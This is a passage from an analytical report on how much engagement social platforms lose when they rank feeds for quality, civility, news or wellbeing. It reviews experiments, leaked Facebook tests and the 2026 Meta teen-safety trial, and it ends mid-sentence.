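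All of these intervals may be too narrow, because Stray and colleagues didn't cluster the standard errors by person. In the toxicity-hiding experiment, clustering made the standard error for Facebook's engagement index 2.7 times as large. If it had the same effect here, none of the changes in active time in the first results table would be statistically significant. The interval for X would run from −3% to +25%, and the one for all three sites from −9% to +4%.

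The groups also differed before the experiment, when people assigned to the new rankers spent 1.1 minutes a day more on Facebook than the control group and 0.9 minutes less on X. Neither gap was statistically significant, so both could easily be chance, but both were larger than the reported effects. Chance gaps tend to shrink over time, and difference-in-differences counts that shrinkage as an effect. If these gaps shrank by 30%, the method would show a loss of 0.33 minutes on Facebook and a gain of 0.27 on X even if the rankers had no effect. The baseline figures are about twice the averages in the main analysis, so the distortion may be only half that size. Shrinking gaps also can't explain the fall on Reddit, where the treated group started slightly lower, but they would produce the opposite movements on Facebook and X that the researchers found puzzling.

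### Is X further from the frontier?

Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform is on the frontier. X's ranking may be poorly tuned, in which case a more civil feed could increase use. The loss from Diverse Approval doesn't refute this, since a poorly tuned feed can still get worse. But there are other possible explanations for the rise on X.

X may tune its feed for likes and replies rather than active time, so a new ranking could gain time at the expense of actions. The number of actions on X rose by 20%, about twice as much as time, so this explanation works only if their weighted total fell. That is possible because the study counted all actions equally, whereas X's value model gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, at least in the August 2026 version. X might also tune its feed mainly for people on phones, which would make the ranking less suited to desktop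 users.

People may also have moved between sites. The experiment changed all three feeds at once, so someone who found Facebook duller could spend the time on X instead. Among people who hadn't used X before the experiment, time on Facebook fell by only 0.02 minutes a day (an interval from −0.19 to +0.14). The loss on Facebook, like the gain on X, came mostly from people who already used X. That fits a shift from one site to the other, but also chance changes among a few heavy users. A test that changed only X's feed would show whether people spent more time on X because its feed was better tuned or because Facebook had become duller.

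The study also can't show that X's feed became better for society while it became more engaging, because polarization is a trait of a person and each person had changed feeds on up to three sites. The fall in polarization may have come from Facebook, where using the site less could itself have contributed.

### Had the effects settled?

Stray and colleagues write that users adjust to a ranking change over about three months, so a six-month experiment probably measured the lasting effect. They cite *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019), a study of how software can learn to recommend for the long run. That paper mentions only changes "over a period of months" and cites two earlier Google studies as evidence, one of search ads and one of more varied recommendations on YouTube. Neither study tested civility or news.

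The paper's model has two kinds of item, "chocolate", which is engaging but lowers satisfaction, and "kale", which is less engaging but raises it. Engagement with an item is the user's satisfaction, from 0 to 1, times the item's appeal, which Mladenov and colleagues set at 8 for chocolate and 2 for kale in one simulation. With their other settings, a user who has long been shown only chocolate has a satisfaction of 0.08 and an engagement of 0.61 per item. After a switch to kale, engagement first drops to 0.15, then passes its old level at the fifth item and eventually reaches 1.85. The model shows how a short test can get the sign of the effect wrong, but it measures time in recommendations and doesn't specify how many days five items represent.

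No participant in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had a changed feed for as long as six months. The bridging rankers started on 6 September and ran for about five months. The other three rankers started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on 21 October. When the last survey opened on 10 January, people with these three rankers had seen a changed Facebook feed for less than twelve weeks, which is shorter than the adjustment period the researchers assume.

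The estimates of active time are also averages over the whole period, including the early weeks when people were still adjusting. Platform staff have estimated that effects on daily active users reach half their final size in a month. If the effect on active time grew smoothly from zero at the same rate, its average over five months would be 72% of the final effect, and an average loss of 2.1% would mean a final loss of about 3%. Monthly results would show whether the effect was still growing, but Stray and colleagues report a single figure.

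Five months is still far longer than the ten days of the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, and long enough for much of the novelty to wear off. But creators had no reason to change what they posted during the five months, because only a tiny share of their audience saw the new rankings.

### More news on YouTube and in news apps

Add News shows that a feed can include up to 15% extra news with no clear change in total time on three sites. Other experiments have also increased people's exposure to news, but few measured the effect on engagement.

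Yu and colleagues (2024) nudged YouTube's recommender to show people more news. According to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), participants watched 1.01 more news videos per active day than the control group. News rose by 12.0 percentage points as a share of what YouTube showed them and by 16.3 points as a share of the videos they watched, a rise of 1.36 points in viewing for each extra point shown. That ratio would have been close to zero if people had skipped the added news, so these users were willing to watch it.

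That doesn't tell us the engagement cost, because the share of news can rise when people watch more news, watch less of everything else, or both. We would need the change in total viewing to measure it. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* also reports a simulation in which language models played the users. Adding news to their feeds raised its share of their engagement by 6.6 or 11.0 points, depending on the amount added. This matches the direction of the YouTube result, but the simulated users had nothing else to do with their time, so the simulation can't show whether people would leave.

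One older test did measure commercial results. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Iizuka and colleagues published in 2021 on Japan's most popular news app. Low-quality articles often attracted many clicks, but people were less likely to read them to the end. When the app limited its personalized recommendations to high-quality articles, ads got more clicks and led to more sales. The gain appeared for every type of ad except those for dating apps and cars. An app funded by ads could therefore earn more even if its articles got fewer clicks.

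*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) reports another early test, in which a news recommender gave more weight to an editorial value called dynamism, mainly by favouring newer articles. Readers saw fresher and more varied articles, and the recommendations were no less accurate. The test ran for ten days with about 1,100 readers, too few to rule out a moderate loss.

### Diversity at Spotify and Aftenposten

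Diversity is a different goal from quality, and the best-known estimate of how much engagement it loses comes from a 2019 experiment at Spotify. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, each saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. One group got suggestions based on the music they listened to, and the other got the podcasts most popular with people of their age, sex and country.

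Personalization raised podcast streams by 28.9% (25.1% to 32.7%). But among people who streamed any podcasts, each person's listening was 11.5% less diverse. The researchers measured diversity by entropy, which is zero for someone who plays only one category of podcast and rises as listening spreads evenly over more categories. Across the whole group, diversity rose by 6.0%, because people's tastes became less alike.

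These results imply that going back from personalized to popular suggestions would cut streams by 22% and make each listener's choices about 13% more diverse. That is a large loss, but Spotify could have increased diversity while losing fewer streams. Neither group had a ranker designed for diversity. A personalized list that replaced two near-duplicates with something different might have kept most of the extra streams.

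The 28.9% increase amounts to about two extra streams per 100 users, and it came from more people trying a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer podcasts with personalized suggestions, and their listening also became less diverse. Holtz and colleagues don't report in their main results whether total time on Spotify changed. They cite earlier research in which Spotify users with more diverse listening were less likely to leave, but that research only observed users, and people who love music may both explore more and stay longer.

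A more recent test at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten seems to show the opposite. It ran from November 2023 to January 2024 and covered about 58,000 subscribers using phones. Editors chose the first four articles on the front page and a few others, and an algorithm ranked the rest by popularity, recency and past clicks. For half of the subscribers, the newspaper added a personalized score with 20% of the weight and reduced the other weights.

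| Measure | Without personalization | With personalization | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles seen per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 | −11.7% |
| Articles clicked per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 | +1.2% |
| Clicks per article seen | 0.52 | 0.60 | +14.6% |
| Seconds per article opened | 103 | 105 | +1.7% |
| Different articles shown per day, all readers | 142 | 245 | +73% |

Readers scrolled less but spent about 3% more time reading, calculated by multiplying clicks by time per article. Views and clicks also spread more evenly across the newspaper's sections, and popular articles' share of clicks fell from 87.6% to 84.0%.

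This result is consistent with Spotify's. Holzleitner and colleagues measured how evenly the whole readership's views and clicks were spread over sections, and this kind of diversity rose at Spotify too. They didn't measure how varied each person's reading was, and individual diversity is what fell at Spotify. The old ranking in their study also gave half of its weight to popularity, so it showed everyone much the same articles and diversity had a lot of room to rise.

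The test changed only the personalized part of the page, so it can't show how many clicks the newspaper loses because of its editors' choices. It does show that a newspaper can add some personalization without giving up its editorial rules. Whether the result counts as a gain depends on how the publisher makes money. Aftenposten sells subscriptions, and its readers found what they wanted with less scrolling, although the researchers didn't measure whether fewer of them cancelled. A social network that places an ad after every few posts would have lost about 12% of its ad slots.

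## What have platforms found when they demoted low-quality content?

When platforms stopped ranking by engagement altogether for some users, those users' activity fell by 10% to 40% on most measures. Narrower demotions seem to reduce use much less. When Facebook strongly demoted posts that users considered bad for the world, people opened the app less often, but in 2020 it found a weaker version that caused no measured loss of use. Platforms have published few exact figures for these narrower changes.

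### What engagement ranking is worth

The engagement lost when a platform drops engagement ranking is a useful comparison for smaller changes. In the best-documented test, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from October to December 2020 and left the others with the normal ranking. The samples were 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton University, 2023).

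According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, compared with the average American monthly user, people with the normal feed spent 73% more time each day and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore reduced active time by 21% (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79).

| Platform | Replacement for the usual ranking | Period | Change in use |
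|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Partly chronological feed | 10 days | −3% active time, still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | Chronological feed | 3 months | −21% active time |
| Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed | 3 months | −10% active time |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Chronological feed | Years | −38% posts seen per day |
| X, 2023 | Chronological feed | 7 weeks | −0.06 SD in self-reported engagement, not significant |
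| Indian short-video app | Random posts | 1 month | −35% active time, −14% posts seen |

The figures for Facebook in 2018, Instagram and Twitter come from Cunningham and colleagues. They also report that several platforms have kept groups of users on chronological feeds for months or years and found that the losses in engagement last.

A chronological feed still has some quality control. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) explains that Twitter hid or labelled rule-breaking tweets for both groups in its experiment. The 38% is therefore roughly what ranking adds on top of those filters.

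A chronological feed is also a weak alternative on a site built for ranking. An expert quoted by Tech Policy Press points out that it would mix posts from every group a user has joined with comments by every friend, and wouldn't penalize people who post constantly. The Bluesky experiment described by Northwestern University included a feed that demoted these "super-posters", which suggests one way to replace engagement ranking without using a chronological feed.

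A chronological feed also doesn't clearly achieve a societal goal. On Facebook it reduced uncivil posts by 43%, but it increased political content by 15% and, as described earlier, also increased content from untrustworthy sources. On Instagram it didn't reduce uncivil posts. A platform that lost a fifth of its active time by making this change would get a feed with mixed societal effects.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, found a smaller effect. The researchers paid American users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and analysed 4,965 people who finished. Switching to the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD (interval 0.03 to 0.25) among people who had been using the chronological feed. Switching it off lowered the index by 0.06 SD (−0.12 to +0.01)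 among those who had been using the algorithm.

The difference between 0.14 and 0.06 could be chance, so it doesn't establish that people miss the algorithm less than they enjoy getting it. The measures of use were also self-reported, and the payment gave people a reason to stay with a feed they disliked. Still, we might expect a smaller loss from switching off, because a chronological feed can contain accounts that the algorithm helped someone find. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who got the algorithm started to follow conservative activists, while people who lost it kept the accounts they already followed.

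News outlets supplied 27% of the posts in X's chronological feed and 11% of those in its algorithmic feed. A platform that wanted more news could add it directly, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did, and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged.

### Random posts for two million people

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest loss of active time. The platform, which Kalra calls TipTop, has about 200 million users in India. It showed randomly chosen posts to 2 million of them and kept the usual ranking for 6 million. Users had consented only through the terms of service, so unlike participants in the browser-extension studies, they hadn't volunteered. Kalra focused on attacks on India's Muslim minority and counted a post as toxic if the platform classed it as political and Google's Perspective software rated it abusive.

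Over a month, the average control user saw 247 posts, of which 19 were toxic. Users with random feeds saw 14% fewer posts and 27% fewer toxic ones. Their active time fell by 35%, so they also spent about a quarter less time on each post. Counting only posts seen would therefore miss more than half of the drop in active time.

The effects differed greatly between users:

| Toxic posts seen before the experiment | Toxic posts in a month, usual feed | Toxic posts in a month, random feed |
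|---|---|---|
| Most | 38 | About 19 |
| Fewest | 10 | About 13 |

Random selection showed the second group about 30% more toxic posts than the algorithm had, because the algorithm had learned to avoid them. The same change made the app worse for everyone.

People who had seen the most toxic content viewed 23% fewer posts, the largest fall of any group. In a survey, they also reported spending more time on other platforms. This matches the experiment that hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, where most of the lost engagement came from people who had previously seen a lot of it, and much of the lost time went to competing platforms.

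*Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026), a summary of the work, attributes the fall in toxic exposure mainly to these people using the app less. The averages from 2025 suggest that the smaller share of toxic posts contributed about as much as the drop in posts seen. If people see 14% fewer posts and the toxic share of those posts falls by 15%, from about 7.7% to 6.5%, toxic exposure falls by 27%.

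Users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in viewing, because they became 18% more likely to share each toxic post they saw. Kalra estimates that the platform lost one rupee of advertising revenue for every 2.5 toxic posts that an average user avoided, or about two rupees per user over the month. In simulations based on the experiment, a mix of random and personalized posts reduced the spread of toxic content with less risk of losing users, but the platform did not test this mix.

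### Facebook's two "bad for the world" tests

Demoting specific posts should reduce engagement less than removing the whole ranking. The clearest public example is a pair of tests reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a *New York Times* article based partly on an internal summary of the results.

Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be called bad for the world. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to former employees, the company chose this question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then tried two ways of demoting them.

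Facebook's first version demoted objectionable posts strongly. People saw fewer of them but opened Facebook less often. The team wrote that the results were good except for this drop in sessions, which led them to try a second version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. People saw more objectionable posts than with the first version, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved it.

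The pair fits the earlier argument that small penalties are cheap because the engagement lost rises with roughly the square of the penalty. Suppose that a penalty of strength s on one post avoids s units of harm and loses s² units of engagement:

| Invented version | Posts demoted | Strength | Harm avoided | Engagement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and narrow | 100 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Weak and broad | 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

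The second version avoids half as much harm as the strong version and loses an eighth as much engagement. Demoting 400 posts at strength 1 would avoid as much harm as the strong version and lose a quarter as much engagement if the extra posts were equally bad. In practice they would be less bad on average, because a model starts with the posts it rates most likely to be bad, so each extension of the list includes more harmless posts.

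The tests don't prove that the curve relating engagement loss to harm avoided has this shape. If the two were proportional, the weak version in the example would lose half as much engagement as the strong one. That loss might have been too small to detect, and the *Times* article doesn't give the size of either effect.

The number of people in the tests also matters. In *Broken Code* (Hendrix, 2023), Jeff Horwitz, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who covered Facebook's leaked documents, said that a data scientist there could quickly run an experiment on 50,000 people. For the example platform used earlier, where people average 20 minutes a day with a standard deviation of 30, a test with 50,000 people in each group would usually miss a loss smaller than 2.7%, or 1.6% after adjusting for earlier use. Facebook could have used far more people, in which case finding no loss would be much stronger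 evidence that there was none.

The team also chose the second version after seeing the first one fail. A company that keeps trying variants until one shows no loss will sometimes pick one whose result was due to chance. This is a modest concern with only two known attempts, but the team may have tried others that the press never reported.

The drop in sessions is still important evidence because it means people came back less often, whereas Facebook's leaders could dismiss a fall in clicks as a side effect of a better feed. The drop may not have lasted, since when Facebook demoted clickbait and YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, the effect on use looked worse in the first weeks than it did later.

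### The post-election news boost

Facebook also ranked better news sources higher in the feed. It gives publishers a score for "news ecosystem quality", which normally plays a minor role in ranking. A few days after the November 2020 election, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to increase the score's weight. According to employees interviewed by Roose and colleagues, CNN, NPR and *The New York Times* became much more visible, while highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

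Some employees wanted to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, replied that Facebook had never planned to make the change permanent. John Hegeman, who ran the feed, said the company would learn from the experience even if it reversed the change.

The reversal doesn't show that reliable news hurts engagement, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. Roose and colleagues give no figure for the effect on use and describe it as unclear. Even a good figure from those weeks might not apply at other times, because people were unusually interested in news while the result was in dispute.

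Facebook also had reasons other than engagement to reject a quality measure. It demoted "hate bait", posts that attract hateful comments without breaking the rules themselves, only in groups. Two people familiar with the discussions said the policy team feared a broader version would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this, saying a broader version could punish publishers for other people's comments and let attackers reduce a page's reach by flooding it with abuse. He said neither politics nor a drop in use had stopped the project. So we can't infer that a societal goal would reduce engagement just because a platform dropped it.

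Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne told the reporters that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that their sources had no authority over these decisions. His statement is compatible with the leaked summary, since sessions are a different measure from time spent. A fall in sessions can also determine whether Facebook uses a particular version of a demotion, even if the company considers many other things.

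### Taking politics out of the ranking

In 2021 Facebook went further with political and health posts. It stopped using predictions of comments and shares to rank them, according to a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*. Facebook had announced only that it would put less emphasis on comments and shares when ranking political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues said they also ranked political and health content differently.

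The Washington Times (2023) reports that Facebook later tried a harsher demotion of all content on "sensitive" topics. As it muted politics, complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through its fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. Users disliked the result. According to Social Media Today, engagement did not rise, although Zuckerberg had hoped a less divisive feed would help usage grow again. According to the *Journal* article excerpted by Election Law Blog, the company then gave up its most aggressive option, which was to stop recommending political content altogether.

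These results count against the idea that people would use Facebook more if it showed them less politics. They don't measure the effect of removing comment and share predictions, because Facebook made several changes over 18 months and many other things affect donations. The internal phrase quoted in Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* suggests that the company could have got similar benefits with smaller losses. To place the policy on a trade-off curve, one would need to know how much use Facebook lost and how much harmful content the policy removed.

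Whether a post was political was also a poor measure of its quality. Demoting all political content affects careful reports on a new law as well as false rumours about it, so some of the lost engagement brings no improvement in quality.

Meta told reporters that it had tested various approaches and chosen changes that reduced political content "while giving people the experiences they want". In January 2025 it announced that it would bring political content back to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. The reversal was part of a wider retreat from moderation, so it is weak evidence about how reducing political content affected engagement.

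### Showing fewer like-minded sources

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), one of the 2020 experiments, gives much better numbers for a targeted demotion. It covered 23,377 users over three months. For half of them, Facebook demoted everything from friends, Pages and groups that shared their politics, including posts that weren't about politics. The demotion was as strong as it could be without leaving some people with nearly empty feeds.

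The demotion reduced like-minded sources from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%. Although it didn't target quality, uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of views, and posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%. Affective polarization and seven other measures of political attitudes did not change detectably.

Nyhan and colleagues describe the effect on active time as not significant (−0.02 SD, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.004). But the number of posts people saw fell from 267 to 255 a day, a statistically significant drop of 4.5%.

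The view counts also allow a rough conversion of the result for active time into percentages. Since 12 fewer views equal about 0.05 SD, one standard deviation must be roughly 240 views, or 90% of the average. If active time varies between people as much as views do, the best estimate is a loss of about 2%, with an interval from a 4.5% loss to a 0.4% gain. It would be safer to describe this as a small loss of active time from a strong demotion affecting about half the feed, far below the 21% lost with a chronological feed, than as a case of no lost use, as the toxicity-hiding study did.

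People also became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw, although their total engagement with such posts fell. They became less likely to engage with each post from the other side, but they saw more of these posts and engaged with more of them in total. Sources with no clear political leaning filled much of the space left by like-minded posts, which may have made the change easier to accept.

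In a third experiment from the same project, Facebook removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 31%, but political news fell by more than half, clicks and reactions declined, and participants knew less about the news. Like the muting of politics, the filter removed good posts along with bad ones. Guess explained that, among reshares, trustworthy sources are even more common than untrustworthy ones.

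All three experiments started from an unusual feed. Cunningham notes in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content by then. The temporary news boost also began during the experiments, so the comparison feed changed partway through. The loss of engagement could have been larger or smaller in a normal year. Facebook had less bad content left to demote, but it had also already given up some engagement for quality.

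The experiments also changed too few feeds to affect what people post, as Milli and colleagues point out about the chronological test.

### Which results become public

The 2020 project had unusual protections. The researchers registered their analysis plans before they had the data, and the academics had the final say over the papers. Meta could not block publication, but it could reject a proposed experiment for legal, privacy or practical reasons. None of the three feed experiments directly demoted toxic or low-quality posts.

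Most of the other evidence reached the public in less reliable ways. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, copied the documents behind much of the reporting, many from teams whose work she did not know directly. Horwitz received more than 20,000 pages and had to contact the researchers to understand their work. YouTube's figure for its tabloid demotion comes from an executive quoted in a business book. At the workshop, platform staff described tests from memory. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that much of the practice remains private.

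Companies have a reason to publish tests in which quality and engagement rose together, and disillusioned employees have a reason to leak the ones where managers chose engagement. Either kind of selection can mislead readers. Suppose a platform runs 20 tests of quality demotions. Each demotion truly reduces active time by 0.5%, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. By chance, about three tests will show a gain. If the company publishes only those, readers will see an average gain of about 0.3%. If someone leaks only the three worst results, readers will see an average loss of about 1.3%. Neither group could find the true figure by scrutinizing the tests they saw.

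Newspapers also have a stake in how Facebook ranks news. *The New York Times* was among the publishers that gained visibility from the boost it reported on, and The Wall Street Journal (2021) disclosed in its article on Facebook's 2018 shift to "meaningful social interactions" that its owner had a commercial deal to supply news to Facebook. These interests are a reason to want the underlying data, but not to dismiss the reporting, because Facebook has disputed the motives described in these stories more than the test results.

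Facebook's older tests may have recorded how much engagement a change gained but not how much hate speech came with it. Horwitz told Hendrix that until late 2019 the company had no working automatic check for whether a change that helped growth also increased hate speech. Once it had one, staff found that six months of growth work had been undoing their efforts to improve the ranking.

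## What does it cost to rank for wellbeing or for what users say they value?

In companies' published tests, ranking videos partly by what users say about them slightly increased use. Whether ranking for wellbeing reduces use is much less clear, because platforms rarely change people's wellbeing by enough to measure.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour interaction with friends and family over professionally made posts, especially videos. He cited research suggesting that passive watching is worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people. He told users that they would spend less time on Facebook, but that the time would be more valuable. Later that month he told investors that Facebook's changes in late 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, had already cut use by about 50 million hours a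 day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

The company also had a less public reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people were posting fewer photos and updates of their own, according to internal documents described in Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether.

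In practice, Facebook's wellbeing goal became a new set of weights on engagement. Facebook measured success in points, with a like worth 1, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text worth 5, and a significant comment or message worth 30. It adjusted the points for how people were connected, but a significant comment scored highly whether the commenter was congratulating someone or arguing with them.

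In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose. Hagey and Horwitz don't give the size of any of these effects, but their directions show that whether a team recorded a loss or a gain would have depended on whether it tracked active time or retention.

The benefit is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In another 2018 test, the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%.

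A survey of that size is fairly strong evidence against a large effect on wellbeing. If the 100,000 people were split evenly between the two groups, it would usually have detected a difference as small as 0.018 standard deviations (SD). If only 10,000 were in the group without the new ranking, it would usually have detected a difference of about 0.03 SD.

The comparison could still miss harm that reached both groups. Some publishers and political parties responded to the new ranking with angrier posts, and people on the old ranking could see those too. This might explain why many users told Facebook in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse, even though satisfaction was slightly higher with the new ranking than without it.

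The new measure, meaningful social interactions, later became an obstacle to other societal goals. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already removed it for political and health posts. Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but, according to Stepanov's notes, would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. Facebook had adopted the measure two years earlier, partly for wellbeing, and was now treating a fall in it as a loss of engagement.

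### Hidden like counts

Instagram tried to improve wellbeing by changing how it displayed posts rather than how it ranked them. Its "Project Daisy" prototype hid a post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), the aim was to relieve teenagers' stress about likes, and internal documents also mentioned improving the company's reputation.

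Cunningham and colleagues report that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general wellbeing. They don't say how it affected use or advertising, so the 2% reduction can't be compared with any loss in either.

The default setting determines how many people get that small benefit. A Meta document from 2021 found that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. If the 2% benefit goes only to people with hidden counts, the average reduction in negative comparison is 0.014% when people have to opt in and 0.7% when counts are hidden by default.

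### Teen protections in court

Defaults were also central to an August 2026 trial in Oakland, California, in which four states accused Meta of misleading the public about harm to children. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team, testified about "Take a Break", which suggests a ten-minute pause when a session passes a set length. His team had wanted Instagram to turn it on automatically for younger teens, but the company refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", he said (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*).

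Volichenko said that switching on such features by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. This sounds like a forecast rather than a test result. In The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, he describes widespread fear inside Instagram that core metrics would drop sharply and that several levels of managers would have to explain why. None of these reports gives the size of the expected loss.

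Few teens used the feature. Volichenko put the share at about 0.2% of weekly teenage users. Internal documents shown to the jury gave a higher figure, 1.8%, possibly because they counted everyone who had turned the feature on, whether or not they then took a break. The figure for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, was 8.7%.

When few teens use the break reminder, it barely reduces total time on Instagram, but it also does little good overall. Suppose that teens use Instagram for 60 minutes a day and that the reminder cuts this by 10 minutes for those who have it. If 0.2% of teens use it, average time falls by 0.03%. If 50% use it, average time falls by 8%. A toxicity penalty might reduce harm without reducing time spent, but a break reminder can't, because it is meant to reduce time spent. It could make up for the lost time only if teens who took breaks were less likely to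 quit the app later.

Meta answered that it had introduced many protections and improved them over time. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the court there were "no silver bullets", according to Michigan Public (2026). He also said Instagram had launched Take a Break even though most teens hadn't wanted it, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports. Under cross-examination, Volichenko agreed that even two in 1,000 meant hundreds of thousands of teens.

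Instagram has since turned the feature on by default for teenagers, as part of the Teen Accounts it launched in 2024. Meta says 97% of users aged 13 to 15 keep the default restrictions. Users that age need a parent's consent to remove the restrictions, so this doesn't show that 97% would choose them.

At an earlier trial in February 2026, Mosseri said that some of Instagram's safety features had "negative effects" on engagement and revenue, according to Daily Sabah. Both sides in these cases had reasons to say that protections reduced engagement and revenue, and little reason to look for ones that didn't. The states wanted to show that Meta had put growth ahead of children, while Meta wanted to show that it had made sacrifices for them.

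In 2020 Meta considered making teenagers' accounts private by default, which would stop many adults from contacting them. Another court filing, reported by The Western Journal, puts the loss at 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year and the benefit at 5.4 million fewer unwanted interactions a day. Over the first year, the change would prevent about 1,300 unwanted interactions for each teenage user lost.

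These are also forecasts, and the plaintiffs chose which ones to quote. A Meta spokesperson said the filing relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to KOAA's *Unsealed court docs allege Meta knew for years about harms*. Meta says in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that in 2021 it announced private accounts as the default for new American users under 16. By then, it was evidently willing to lose some users or no longer expected to.

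The Oakland trial ended without a verdict on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (Newsday, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta then urged YouTube and TikTok to join it in setting time limits for teens (Holt, *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*, 2026). Common limits would make it harder for teens to switch to a rival app after reaching one app's limit, which might reduce the cost to each company.

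### Why changes in wellbeing are hard to detect

Ranking changes usually move broad measures such as wellbeing or polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months, Cunningham and colleagues report. A feed is a small part of most people's lives, and how they feel also depends on their health, work and family. With the sample-size formula used earlier, and no adjustment for how people felt beforehand, a study needs this many answers:

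| True effect on wellbeing | Survey answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 6,400 |
| 0.02 SD | 40,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 160,000 |

A large platform has many users, but most of them ignore surveys. If a test includes 10 million people and 1% answer a question about wellbeing, the platform knows the active time of all 10 million but the wellbeing of only 100,000. Measured in standard deviations, the margin of error for wellbeing is therefore ten times as wide. A manager deciding whether to launch the change would know how much it reduces active time much more precisely than how much it improves wellbeing. In a 2020 document, Facebook staff described measures of sentiment as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions.

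Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a new ranking improves wellbeing by 0.3 SD for the 5% of users with an eating disorder and does nothing for anyone else, the average effect is 0.015 SD. Detecting that takes about 71,000 answers per group. A study of only the affected users would need about 180 per group, but the researchers would have to identify those users first.

Narrower questions work better than questions about general wellbeing. Staff from one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that they could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that general wellbeing was much harder to improve. Facebook and Instagram ran a regular survey asking whether people had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past week. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe,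 though no less common.

Larger effects on wellbeing have come from more drastic changes. In a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Plaintiffs suing Meta say the company then stopped the research. Internally, Meta argued that negative media coverage had tainted the results.

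That objection is reasonable, since people know when they have quit Facebook, and those who have heard that it is harmful may expect to feel better. Even if the result is right, it compares using Facebook with not using it, so it doesn't show which posts Facebook should demote. Quitting also reduces engagement by 100% for as long as it lasts.

In the experiment described earlier, hiding toxic posts worsened anxiety and depression by three times the usual limit for ranking changes, so a platform can't treat lower toxicity as proof of higher wellbeing.

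### How a survey answer becomes part of the ranking

Item surveys ask about a single video or post. Five steps turn the answers into a ranking signal:

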